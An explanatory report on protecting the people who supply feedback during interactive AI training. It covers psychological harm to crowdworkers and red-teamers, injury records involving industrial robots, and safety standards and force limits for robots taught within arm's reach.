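# Protecting the people who supply feedback during interactive AI training

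## How people train AI systems and robots, and what can harm them

In interactive training, a person responds to the behaviour of an AI system or robot while it is still learning, and those responses change what it does next. Companies use it to make chatbots helpful and to stop them giving abusive or dangerous answers. Engineers use it to teach robot arms jobs that are hard to program. A feedback source is the person whose demonstrations, corrections, ratings or test results the system learns from. A human teacher is a feedback source who trains a robot, whether by touch, remote control, rating or stopping it. The work is inherently hazardous because the person deals with the system before it has learned to behave well. A robot arm can strike or crush its teacher. A chatbot can produce hatred or descriptions of abuse for hours, often because someone's job is to provoke such output.

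### The training loop

The training loop has five steps. First, the system acts, as when a robot arm reaches for a part or a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) answers a question. A person responds, perhaps by pushing the arm or by marking one answer as better than another. Software stores the response as data. Engineers use the data to update the system. Then the person sees the new behaviour, and the loop begins again.

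*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and well-documented case at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers (people who take small paid tasks online) chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and they picked one each time. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to predict which reply a person would choose, then used its scores to train the chatbot by trial and error. They repeated this roughly weekly and had crowdworkers chat with each new version, so someone who stayed with the project could meet several versions, each shaped partly by earlier choices.

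The practice has since grown. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. The main signal came from trained annotators' choices, and some came from ordinary users' behaviour, such as whether they kept talking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats training from human feedback as an ongoing process, rarely finished in a single pass.

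In *RoboCopilot* (2025), a robot starts from human demonstrations and then tries the task while a person watches. When it fails, the person takes over by remote control, and the software adds the correction to the training data. The robot needs less help as it improves, so the person tends to be busiest when it performs worst. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, describe current methods for trial-and-error learning on real robots as still dependent on frequent human corrections.

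### Forms of feedback

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes three forms of feedback a person can give a robot arm that is learning to fit a leg to a chair. In a *demonstration*, the teacher guides the arm by hand through the whole task. In a *correction*, the arm attempts the task alone and brings the leg in at the wrong angle, so the teacher pushes the arm to straighten the leg as it moves. A *preference label* is a judgement that one output or motion is better than another. In this task, the teacher watches several attempts and ranks them.

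*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes demonstrations, which do not depend on anything the robot has done, from corrections, which start from imperfect behaviour. This matters for safety because anyone who corrects by hand must reach for an arm that is already moving and doing the wrong thing. Ranking requires no touch, though Mehta and Losey note that the teacher and the robot may still share a space. It also provides less information. In the terms of *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a ranking is evaluative feedback (how well the robot did), while a push is corrective feedback (how to do it better).

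An *intervention* occurs when a person stops the system or takes over from it, and this is used as a training signal. The system can learn from when the person intervenes as well as from what they do. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise a simulated robot through three handling tasks, with 24 training runs in all. The people mostly stepped in after progress had stalled or gone backwards for a while, whereas simulated supervisors are often programmed to react to a single bad move. What the people did next was often worse than the best available action. The simulated robot could not hit them, so the study doesn't show when people would step in beside a real arm.

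The other two forms are used with language models. In a *written prompt with a rated reply*, a worker might ask for help editing a letter, receive two drafts and mark the more useful one. This was the everyday task of Anthropic's crowdworkers. *Red-teaming* means trying to make a model produce harmful output so that developers can find and fix the fault, and it produces a *red-teaming report*. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 US crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly. Each worker chose a topic, wrote a short description of the planned attack and then talked to the assistant, usually for one to four turns. The worker picked the *more* harmful of two replies at every turn and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end. Five of these conversations made up one task. The researchers then trained a scoring model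 to give low marks to the kind of reply the workers had picked, so that they could use it to steer later chatbots away from such replies.

### Why this differs from labelling a fixed dataset

*Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) contrasts a newer, interactive approach with the traditional one, in which people supply a fixed batch of demonstrations, engineers train the robot on it, and the demonstrators' involvement ends before the robot does anything on its own. Someone who labels a folder of photographs is in a similar position. Some of the photographs may be disturbing, but a supervisor could in principle screen them first, and nothing the labeler does changes the next picture. In interactive training, nobody can screen the model's output in advance because the model produces it during the session.

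A robot that is still learning is hard to predict because its behaviour is unfinished. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that robots once replayed recorded motions but now generalise from what their teachers show them, and a teacher often cannot tell what a robot has learned until it moves. One of their examples is a powered frame worn on the legs. The wearer tries walking patterns selected by the software, says which felt better, and receives new ones, so they physically feel the system's behaviour change as it learns.

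Red-teamers must also seek out the system's worst behavior. Bai and colleagues noticed that their ordinary conversations improved as they went on, while the red-teaming conversations got steadily nastier because workers kept choosing the more harmful reply. Ganguli and colleagues found that larger models trained on human feedback were harder to provoke than smaller ones trained in the same way. If training works, a red-teamer's successful attack may make the model harder to provoke in the next round, and perhaps require the red-teamer to write something more extreme.

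Interactive training overlaps with fixed labelling. Some of Meta's annotators judged the last reply in a finished conversation, while others chatted with the character live and judged each reply as it arrived. Both kinds of work fed the same training loop, but only the live chatters helped produce the content they then had to read.

### Two routes to harm

Training a robot can physically harm the teacher through contact or strain. A moving machine can hit, pinch or crush someone. Repeatedly guiding a heavy arm through the same motion can strain the teacher's body, as can long spells of teleoperation, which is controlling a robot from a distance, often with a headset or hand controllers. The learning method can affect safety as much as the hardware does. Mehta and Losey avoided trial-and-error learning partly because it may not be safe while someone has their hands on the robot arm.

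The other way people can be harmed is through exposure to disturbing material, measured by how much they see or write, how severe it is, and how long the exposure lasts. Exposure can vary greatly between workers. In Ganguli and colleagues' project, about 50 workers produced some 80 per cent of nearly 39,000 attacks, or roughly 600 each.

Writing harmful material may hurt people more than reading it. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, interviewed a red-teamer who studied white supremacist blogs to learn their language and share it with the team. They concluded that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor" and argue that taking part in something distressing can hurt in ways that watching does not. Their argument is plausible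 but largely untested on red-teamers, and most of the support for it comes from other settings. US veterans who had killed in war reported more symptoms of trauma than those who had not, even after researchers adjusted for exposure to violence. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real still showed bodily signs of stress, and some stress remained when the learner existed only as text. The text condition is closer to red-teaming, but it measured a reaction during the session, not lasting illness.

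The material people work with can also be about them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 people with ties to South Korea's less prestigious regional universities and had them prompt a model to produce text expressing the prejudice they had faced. The participants reported stress, but also a stronger sense of agency from protecting others.

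Four terms for psychological harm recur in this field:

- Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a diagnosis marked by intrusive memories, avoidance, low mood and heightened alertness after trauma, and its criteria allow for repeated exposure through work.
- Secondary traumatic stress, as NCTSN, the US National Child Traumatic Stress Network, defines it, is distress from hearing about another person's first-hand trauma, with symptoms that resemble those of PTSD.
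- Burnout, in WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), is a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress that nobody has successfully managed, with exhaustion as one of its marks.
- Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own values.

Of these, only PTSD is a formal diagnosis. WHO does not class burnout as a medical condition. CIPSRT, a Canadian institute that studies the health of public safety workers, notes that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists secondary traumatic stress, and its *Glossary of Terms* makes the same point about moral injury. Moral injury needs particular care as a term because writers on red-teaming rely on it heavily. In *Moral injury*, Litz (2025), who helped formalise the concept in 2009, calls the science immature and counts only 331 peer-reviewed empirical studies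 among 2,569 publications with the phrase in their titles. His interviews with soldiers and veterans suggest that doing wrong and witnessing it have partly different effects, which fits the distinction between writing harmful material and reading it. Nobody knows yet whether the finding applies to people who do this work at a computer.

### Labelers, red-teamers and content moderators

A labeler, also called an annotator, rates or categorises content or model outputs for training. A red-teamer attacks a model to find its faults. A content moderator decides whether what users post breaks a platform's rules, and usually does not train AI directly. The jobs overlap. Of the 67 workers Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 25 did more than one, and four of the nine red-teamers did all three.

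Most of the research concerns moderators. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) found little empirical work on the psychological effects of red-teaming and proposed learning from moderation, which involves much the same categories of material: graphic violence, hate speech, child abuse and self-harm. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) identifies a similar gap for crowdworkers, since research on how organisations can protect people has concentrated on full-time moderators. Moderation research also draws on studies of other occupations. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* starts from the larger body of evidence on police and social workers. A claim about red-teamers may therefore rest on two analogies, one between red-teamers and moderators and another between moderators and police or social workers.

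Comparing red-teamers to content moderators is reasonable for the material they see but less so for the work they do. A moderator may have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and make thousands in a shift. The red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey spent a median of 15 hours a week with such content, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40. Fewer hours should mean less harm, but red-teamers also write the material, and nobody has established how these differences balance out. Employment also differs. According to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, most labelling work is done in low-paid regions such as East Africa, India and the Philippines.

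The risk to labelers depends on what they label. When Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied moderators' mental health in *I've Seen Enough*, they included data labelers only in the comparison group, with technical support staff. That design is sensible if the labelers handle mostly harmless data, and it is a good reason not to apply moderators' rates of illness to labelers in general. But labelers' work may be becoming more like moderators' work. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), automation is taking over routine labeling and leaving people with hate speech, trauma-related data and simulated attacks. In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, Gonzalez and Matias (2025) put the number of people who review harmful content for AI and social media in the hundreds of thousands, and found that researchers still struggle to measure their mental health well.

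The remaining questions are how much physical and mental harm people suffer when they supply feedback, what reduces that harm, and whether the risk of it changes their feedback and therefore what the system learns. Protections can also change the feedback, which is easy to overlook. Anthropic let its crowdworkers switch from red-teaming to the ordinary helpfulness task and encouraged them to pick topics they could tolerate. These measures are humane, but they may also mean that a model is tested least on the subjects people find hardest to bear.

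## Injury records of people who program robots or work beside them

The main US injury databases have no category for people hurt while teaching a robot that learns. Estimates of the physical danger therefore have to start from injuries to people who run, repair, program or work near ordinary industrial robots. Most of those robots repeat fixed movements in factories, but their accident records still show how robots injure people and sometimes what the person was doing at the time.

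### Compensation claims in Ohio

The largest set of robot injury claims that researchers have analysed comes from Ohio, where a state-run insurer covers about two-thirds of workers. For *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "teach pendant" (the handheld device people use to program an arm) and found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers separately read and scored each one on a five-point scale, from definitely robot-related to definitely not. The study included claims that all three gave one of the top two scores, and the team discussed uncertain claims until they agreed. That left 1,076 claims.

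Most of the injuries were minor. About 85 per cent of the claims were "medical-only", meaning the insurer paid at most for treatment and the worker missed no more than seven days. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. One claim was for a death. But six workers could never return to any kind of work, and their claims made up about half of the total cost of $8.3 million.

Contact with objects or equipment, a category broader than being hit by a robot, caused 57.9 per cent of the claims. It covers 301 people struck by something, 144 caught or compressed, and 165 who struck themselves against something, which could include a worker who stood up and hit a motionless robot arm. Overexertion caused another 20.6 per cent, often when people lifted robot parts or loaded workpieces again and again. A teacher guiding a heavy arm might exert themselves in a similar way.

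Over the 20 years, the number of claims fell by 51 per cent, and claims for longer absences fell by 61 per cent. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology contributed. They had no reliable employee numbers for some employers, so they could not calculate injury rates. A rate divides injuries by the number of people at risk or, better, by the hours they spend within the robot's reach. Without rates, the fall could reflect safer robots, fewer factory jobs or a greater reluctance to file claims. In manufacturing, claims dropped from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

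Suresh and colleagues put 75.7 per cent of the claims in the study's "collaborative" category, which seems to mean that a person was working with a robot, whatever its design. Reviewers used the label for applications such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, all of which ordinary industrial robots do. The only alternative, apart from "undetermined", was "autonomous/automatic", and just 34 claims received that label. Welders were the largest occupational group, and claims were more common near the start of the period, whereas safety standards for collaborative arms arrived in 2012 and 2016. The category therefore doesn't show that cobots, the robots designed to work next to people, cause most robot injuries, and it is poor evidence about the lighter, force-limited arms that people often teach by hand.

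The true number of injuries is higher than 1,076. The data leave out most very large employers in Ohio, which insure themselves, as well as the self-employed and many people on temporary or irregular contracts. Some injured workers never file a claim because they fear retaliation or do not understand the system.

### Severe injuries and deaths

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders, Şener and Chen identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in severe injury reports held by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots were involved in 54 accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. By contrast, Suresh and colleagues found fewer than five amputations in 20 years of Ohio compensation claims. The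 OSHA reports leave out the cuts and bruises that dominate compensation claims, so they cannot show how severe a typical accident is, but they do show which parts of the body are most exposed. Sanders, Şener and Chen call for sensors that can detect individual extremities, which matters for a teacher whose fingers are on or near the robot's arm.

In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years of records from the national census of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots were involved in 34. In 32 cases, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. The descriptions of 24 deaths mention maintenance, and 12 of those people were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In all three tasks, a person approaches a robot because it has stopped working properly, much as a teacher reaches for an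 arm that is doing the wrong thing.

Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 descriptions from the first half of the period and 16 of the 22 from the second. Layne warns against reading much into the difference because the later descriptions were more detailed. The number of deaths stayed between seven and nine in each of the five- or six-year periods Layne compared. Robot installations grew severalfold worldwide over roughly the same years, so deaths per robot may have fallen, but Layne did not calculate a rate.

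Even a count of deaths depends on what people call a robot. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier figure of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015 from NIOSH, the US government's occupational safety research institute, where Layne also worked. That is 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. A broader definition of "robot" probably explains much of the gap. Counts for Ohio also differ, with six deaths in Layne's study and one death claim in the compensation study. Some of the six may have happened before 2001, when the compensation study begins, and others at large companies that insure themselves.

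### Where the claim about programming comes from

Safety guidance often warns that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, while people are programming, setting up or repairing the machine. If so, learning robots might be especially dangerous to work with, because training resembles a long period of programming and adjustment.

The evidence for the warning is old and thin. Layne takes it from OSHA's technical manual for safety inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*. OSHA attributes it to studies in Sweden and Japan but gives no figures. A much earlier paper, *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986), gives some from a 1984 report by a researcher named Carlsson on 36 accidents that injured Swedish workers. Fifteen happened during repair, programming or setup and 14 during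 normal operation, which supports "many" but not "most". The summary also combines programming with repair, so it is unclear how many of the 15 people were programming.

Sanderson and colleagues describe a series of 18 accidents in Japan in which an important factor was that people had entered the robot's reach without authorisation. They also describe four other Japanese accidents that were fatal, only one of which clearly involved repair. In that case, a repairman climbed a safety fence while the robot was running. Another worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, and a third restarted a robot before getting clear of it. The fourth died because a colleague started a welding robot without realising that he was still within its reach.

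Sanderson and colleagues also investigated a death in the United States in 1984. An experienced operator entered a robot's work area while the robot was running automatically, perhaps to clean scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole", which the company had installed to stop erratic movements of the arm. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. One of the four examples in OSHA's manual is an almost identical accident, which suggests that at least some of the manual's evidence is about 40 years old.

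The Swedish figures may still understate how dangerous programming and repair are, because factory robots spend most of their time in normal operation, usually with people outside a fence. If repair, programming and setup took up a tenth of a robot's running time but caused half the accidents, each hour of that work would be nine times as dangerous as an hour of normal operation. Sanderson and colleagues report no hours for the Swedish series, so it can't be used to check this. They cite one rate, of one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977, but it is per robot, not per person or per hour of contact, and it comes from the early years of industrial robotics.

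The way accidents happen probably carries over to learning robots. OSHA describes a robot that moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker. Its possible explanations include that the worker had a poor view, did not know what the program would do, or lacked an enabling device, a control the worker must hold for the robot to move. Someone teaching a learning robot normally does not know how it will move next.

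A death in 2018 resembles the training loop even more closely. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a 63-year-old employee entered a robotic cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the adjustment. The employee watched three robots complete two cycles without trouble. During the third, the employee stepped into one robot's area, and the robot came down on the employee's head. These factory robots were repeating cycles, whereas two good attempts by a learning robot are an even weaker guide to the third, because an update in between can change how it moves.

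The accident rate among these workers can't be applied to people who train learning robots. The Swedish workers dealt with industrial machines of the 1970s and early 1980s, while many of today's research arms are lighter and limit how hard they can push. But people programming a factory robot normally run it at reduced speed, while a learning robot may have to practise at the speed of the real task. The first difference lowers the risk and the second raises it, and we can't tell from accident records which matters more.

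### Why injured robot teachers are hard to count

In the data Layne used, robots had no injury code of their own. Surgical robots, for example, shared one with X-ray machines and other medical equipment. Layne, like Suresh and colleagues, therefore had to search for keywords. When Layne wrote, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots. These codes would make robot injuries easier to find, but researchers could identify people injured while teaching a robot only if reports also included the fact that the robot was learning and the person was training it.

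Existing reports rarely go into that much detail. Suresh and colleagues tried to establish whether each robot was in a cage and whether its power was on, but could not determine the first for 55 per cent of the claims or the second for a third. They did not classify claims by whether the person was teaching or programming the robot. If a robot arm hit an engineer in Ohio while it was learning, the case would probably be recorded as an engineer struck by an object. An injury to a volunteer in a university experiment might not be recorded at all, because workers' compensation is meant for workers.

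Investigations of single accidents give more detail. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) describes the death of a warehouse worker in Washington State in 2015. A driverless forklift had stopped because its sensors detected an obstruction, probably a piece of torn plastic. The worker apparently removed the plastic without first pressing the emergency stop. The forklift started again automatically, and its raised forks came down on him.

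They also describe two injuries to people using remote-controlled demolition robots. One operator wore the controller at his waist and bumped it against the machine while moving a cable. The machine moved and pinned him against a wall. The other was standing in a tight space when the machine shifted and crushed his foot. Remote control offers little protection to an operator who stands next to the machine.

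### Injuries and near misses in robot development

Public evidence of injuries to people who train learning robots is scarce. The publicized cases are mostly near misses or accidents with conventional industrial robots, and several are based on untested allegations.

Two of the industrial cases come from the carmaker Tesla. Ivanova (2023), in *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding*, relays an account by two unnamed witnesses, first published by the news outlet The Information. In 2021, an engineer at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, began work on three robots without realising that one was still on. According to the witnesses, it pinned him against a surface and drew blood from his back and arm until a colleague hit the emergency stop. Tesla reported to the county that a robot had given a worker a "laceration, cut or open wound", which supports the claim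 that a robot injured someone but not the other details. Despite the headline, nothing in the account suggests that the robot attacked him, or that it was learning.

The other case is a lawsuit. Manufacturing Dive reports that Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, is seeking $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc. He alleges that an industrial arm knocked him unconscious in July 2023 while he was helping an engineer take it apart at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, so the case does not involve robot training.

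In September 2026, iefimerida's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026), a Greek news report, described an engineer in China who narrowly avoided being kicked in the face while testing a robot made by Unitree, a Chinese company that develops humanoid robots. Test staff are not necessarily training the robot, but they often face the same danger as people who do, because both stand near a machine that may behave unexpectedly.

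The other incident appears in a whistleblower's lawsuit against Figure AI, a US company that builds humanoid robots. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He says the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes his claim that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed the employee standing beside it. The punch allegedly left a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Gruendel also says that, in impact tests, he measured forces 20 times the threshold of pain and calculated that they were more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult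 skull.

Figure AI denies the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. Gizmodo's account of the complaint mentions no injury and does not make clear whether the employee near the refrigerator was training the robot. For measuring the danger, the most important allegation may be that Figure AI had no formal system for reporting incidents when Gruendel arrived. He also says he later came to believe that near misses were going untracked. If other developers work in the same way, the shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that robots rarely hit, or nearly hit, the people who train them.

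## Safety engineering for robots taught within arm's reach

Nobody knows how often learning robots hurt their teachers, but engineers can calculate how far an arm will travel before it stops and how hard it will hit someone. They use these calculations to design several layers of protection. A light arm with rounded edges does less damage. Safety controls limit the arm's speed and force, or stop it. The learning algorithm can steer away from motions that look dangerous. The hardware and the safety controls have to work even when the algorithm is wrong, which it often is early in training.

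The main rules for industrial robots are in ISO 10218, a two-part international standard. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. New editions of both came out in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU listed them in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. Machines built to them are therefore legally presumed to meet the EU safety requirements the standards cover.

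### Reduced speed, the enabling switch and the emergency stop

A person who programs a factory robot often stands near it and moves it with a teach pendant. For this work, Part 1 provides a manual reduced-speed mode. ANSI, the US standards institute, says the operator should select the mode with a switch that locks in each position, or with an equivalent such as an access code. IBF Solutions lists reduced speed as a mandatory safety function, capped at 250 mm per second. OSHA gives the same figure and applies it to any part of the installation, so the limit covers the robot's elbow as well as its gripper.

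The programmer also holds a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing harder, because a frightened person may clench a hand instead of opening it.

Low speed gives the person time to use the switch. Suppose a teacher takes half a second to notice a bad movement and react. The distance the robot travels in that time is its speed multiplied by the reaction time:

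- At 0.25 m/s, it travels 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 m, or 12.5 cm.
- At 1 m/s, it travels 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 m, or 50 cm.

The arm also travels while braking, and its braking distance grows with the square of its speed. If it slows at 2 m/s², it needs 1.6 cm to stop from 0.25 m/s and 25 cm from 1 m/s. Including the distance covered during an illustrative half-second reaction time, the totals are about 14 cm and 75 cm. A teacher whose hand is 20 cm from the arm could therefore stop it in time only at the slower speed. Someone who is tired or watching the workpiece may take longer than half a second to react.

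The emergency stop is a backup. Engineers grade the reliability of safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. IBF Solutions gives a default of level c for the emergency stop, lower than the level d it gives for reduced speed, the enabling function and the protective stop, which sensors or guards trigger automatically. The emergency stop also depends on someone reaching the button, which a pinned person may be unable to do. In the reported accident at Tesla's Texas factory, a colleague had to press it.

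A learning robot cannot be kept at reduced speed when it has to practise a task, such as throwing, at full speed. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that Part 2 also allows an optional high-speed manual mode, but only for checking a program and only with a three-position switch. A robot that practises on its own fits neither manual mode well, because nobody is directing its movements. Its teacher needs the kinds of protection that engineers use when a robot runs automatically.

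### Keeping a distance or limiting the force of contact

Speed and separation monitoring replaces a fence with sensors. Scanners or cameras detect how close a person is, and the controller slows the robot as the gap shrinks and stops it before contact. The minimum gap must allow for how far both the person and the robot move while the system reacts and brakes. If that takes 0.3 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 48 cm before the robot has stopped. The method for calculating this gap is now a binding part of the standard.

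Separation monitoring works well for a teacher who watches and ranks a robot's attempts, but it can't protect one who has to touch the arm. For demonstrations, engineers can use hand-guided control, in which the robot moves only while the person guides it and holds down a switch. Hand-guided control doesn't work for corrections, because the teacher makes them while the arm is moving on its own.

Corrections therefore usually need power and force limiting, which keeps the force and pressure of contact with a person below set thresholds. OSHA describes two ways to do this. The manufacturer can build an arm that is too light, slow or weak to cause injury, or sensors in the joints can detect contact and make the controller slow or stop the arm.

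The 2025 edition of Part 1 gives the weakest robots their own category, Class I. Hartmann and colleagues give its limits as an arm mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 N and a speed of 250 mm per second. A force of 50 N is roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag of rice, and it is below the lowest force limit in the standard's model of the human body, which is 65 N, for the face. A Class I robot holding a sharp tool could still cut someone with much less force.

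A force-limited arm is more dangerous to stand beside when it holds a knife than when it holds a sponge. This is partly why ISO (2025) dropped the term "collaborative robot" from Part 2 and now applies "collaborative" only to an application. Engineers can combine methods, letting a robot move quickly while nobody is near and limiting its contact force when someone approaches.

### How fast a robot may hit a hand

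The contact thresholds come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. Part 2 absorbed most of its requirements in 2025, and Hartmann and colleagues found that the contact limits had not changed. The limits now appear in Annex M, which is informative, so the numbers are guidance. But the main text still requires engineers to assess contact and check it against limits, so in practice it is hard to avoid using the annex.

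The limits are forces, but a controller needs to know how fast the robot may move. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the link step by step. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses and the soft tissue between them as a spring. When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force is at its peak, and the spring has absorbed this much energy:

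energy = ½mv²

Here *v* is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, and *m* is their combined effective mass:

m = (robot mass × body-part mass) / (robot mass + body-part mass)

The result is always smaller than either mass alone, because a light hand gets knocked away before it absorbs all the robot's energy. A spring of stiffness *k*, compressed until it pushes back with force *F*, stores F²/2k. If *F* is the highest permitted force, setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

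v = F / √(mk)

The standard approximates a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the load, which gives 10 kg for an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper. For hands and fingers, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the specification's values as a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m in the formula) and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The 140 N limit applies to sustained contact. For the first half-second it doubles to 280 N, as *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) confirms for the back of the hand.

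If the hand is free to recoil, the combined effective mass is (10 × 0.6) / 10.6, or about 0.57 kg. A hand against a table cannot move away, so the effective mass is the full 10 kg.

| Situation | Force limit | Effective mass | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand free to recoil, brief contact | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand against a surface, brief-contact limit | 280 N | 10 kg | 0.32 m/s |
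| Hand against a surface, sustained-contact limit | 140 N | 10 kg | 0.16 m/s |

*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives similar results for two real arms. Where the arm could clamp a person's hand, the permitted speed was 0.13 m/s for a Universal Robots arm and 0.16 m/s for a lighter KUKA arm. The higher limit for brief contact doubled these speeds to 0.26 and 0.32 m/s.

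Engineers can reasonably disagree about which limit applies to a short, sharp impact on a hand that is against a table. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) sets out four interpretations of this case, because the hand counts as trapped under one definition and the contact counts as brief under another. Two careful engineers could therefore approve speeds for the same robot that differ by a factor of two.

The example also shows that the 250 mm/s teaching speed is not always safe. At that speed, the 10 kg arm would press a trapped hand with a peak force of about 217 N, well above the 140 N limit for sustained contact. Reduced speed protects people mainly by giving them time to move away or stop the robot, but a trapped hand can't move away. Removing places where a hand could get caught may protect a teacher more than slowing the arm a little further.

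The formula covers only the energy of the impact. A motor can keep pushing after the impact, as the robot did in the fatal 1984 accident, when it stalled against a man's chest. Engineers therefore also need to limit the motors' force or make the arm back away after contact.

The limits are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Zanella and colleagues trace many of them to tests on 100 healthy adults, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the body until it began to hurt. The specification multiplies these results to get limits for sudden impacts. Pain usually begins well before injury, which provides a safety margin, but people differ, and a narrow tool concentrates the same force on a smaller area. Where pressure is the limiting factor, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed.

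The shortcut for estimating the robot's mass can also give a figure that is too high or too low. An arm's effective mass in a collision depends on its posture and the direction in which it hits. Zanella and colleagues warn that the shortcut is often too cautious, but that in some postures it underestimates the mass and permits too much speed. A learning robot may well try postures that nobody has checked for this error.

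### Why learning makes a risk assessment harder

Before a conventional robot starts work, engineers list its tasks, imagine what could go wrong at each step, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can do this because they know what the robot will do. A learning robot has to explore by trying actions to find out which ones work, so it will make some motions that nobody has approved or even imagined.

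Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, objected that the draft of ISO/TS 15066 required the hardware, software, workspace and task to be available for assessment in finished form. A robot that learns a new task from a worker on the factory floor has no finished task to assess. They argued that people need protection both while they teach a task and while the robot performs it, so the learning process and each newly learned task need a safety check.

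One of their reasons was that a robot learning by trial and error from rewards and penalties must sometimes do undesirable things to discover that they are undesirable. This may be harmless if it drops a block, but not if it swings at the teacher's head. Another was that a safe demonstration does not guarantee a safe result. In an earlier experiment they cite, a robot learned to swing up a pendulum by watching a person, but its hand moved quite differently from the person's because its grip and hand structure were different.

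Eder and colleagues proposed a research agenda but did not test it experimentally. They suggested writing safety requirements into the learning algorithm, trying new behaviour in simulation first, and using software to monitor the robot as it runs. Checking what a robot is doing now is easier than predicting everything it might do.

The 2025 standard deals with some of this. Its list of tasks to consider in a risk assessment grew from 10 to 22 and now includes changes to the application. But ISO also counts the task program as part of the application that engineers assess. If each training update changes how the robot performs its task, then strictly speaking it changes what they approved. Engineers could not repeat the whole assessment after every update to a robot that learns continuously, so the practical alternative is to assess limits on speed, force and space that hold whatever the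 robot learns.

*Correct Me if I am Wrong*, by Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), describes CEILing, an interactive method that relies heavily on the teacher for safety. A person watches a robot arm and uses a gamepad to correct it or mark its behaviour as bad. Chisari and colleagues acknowledge that untrained systems are likely to behave dangerously, and they count on the teacher to stop the robot when this happens. They also start with 10 demonstrations, which makes the robot's first attempts less random.

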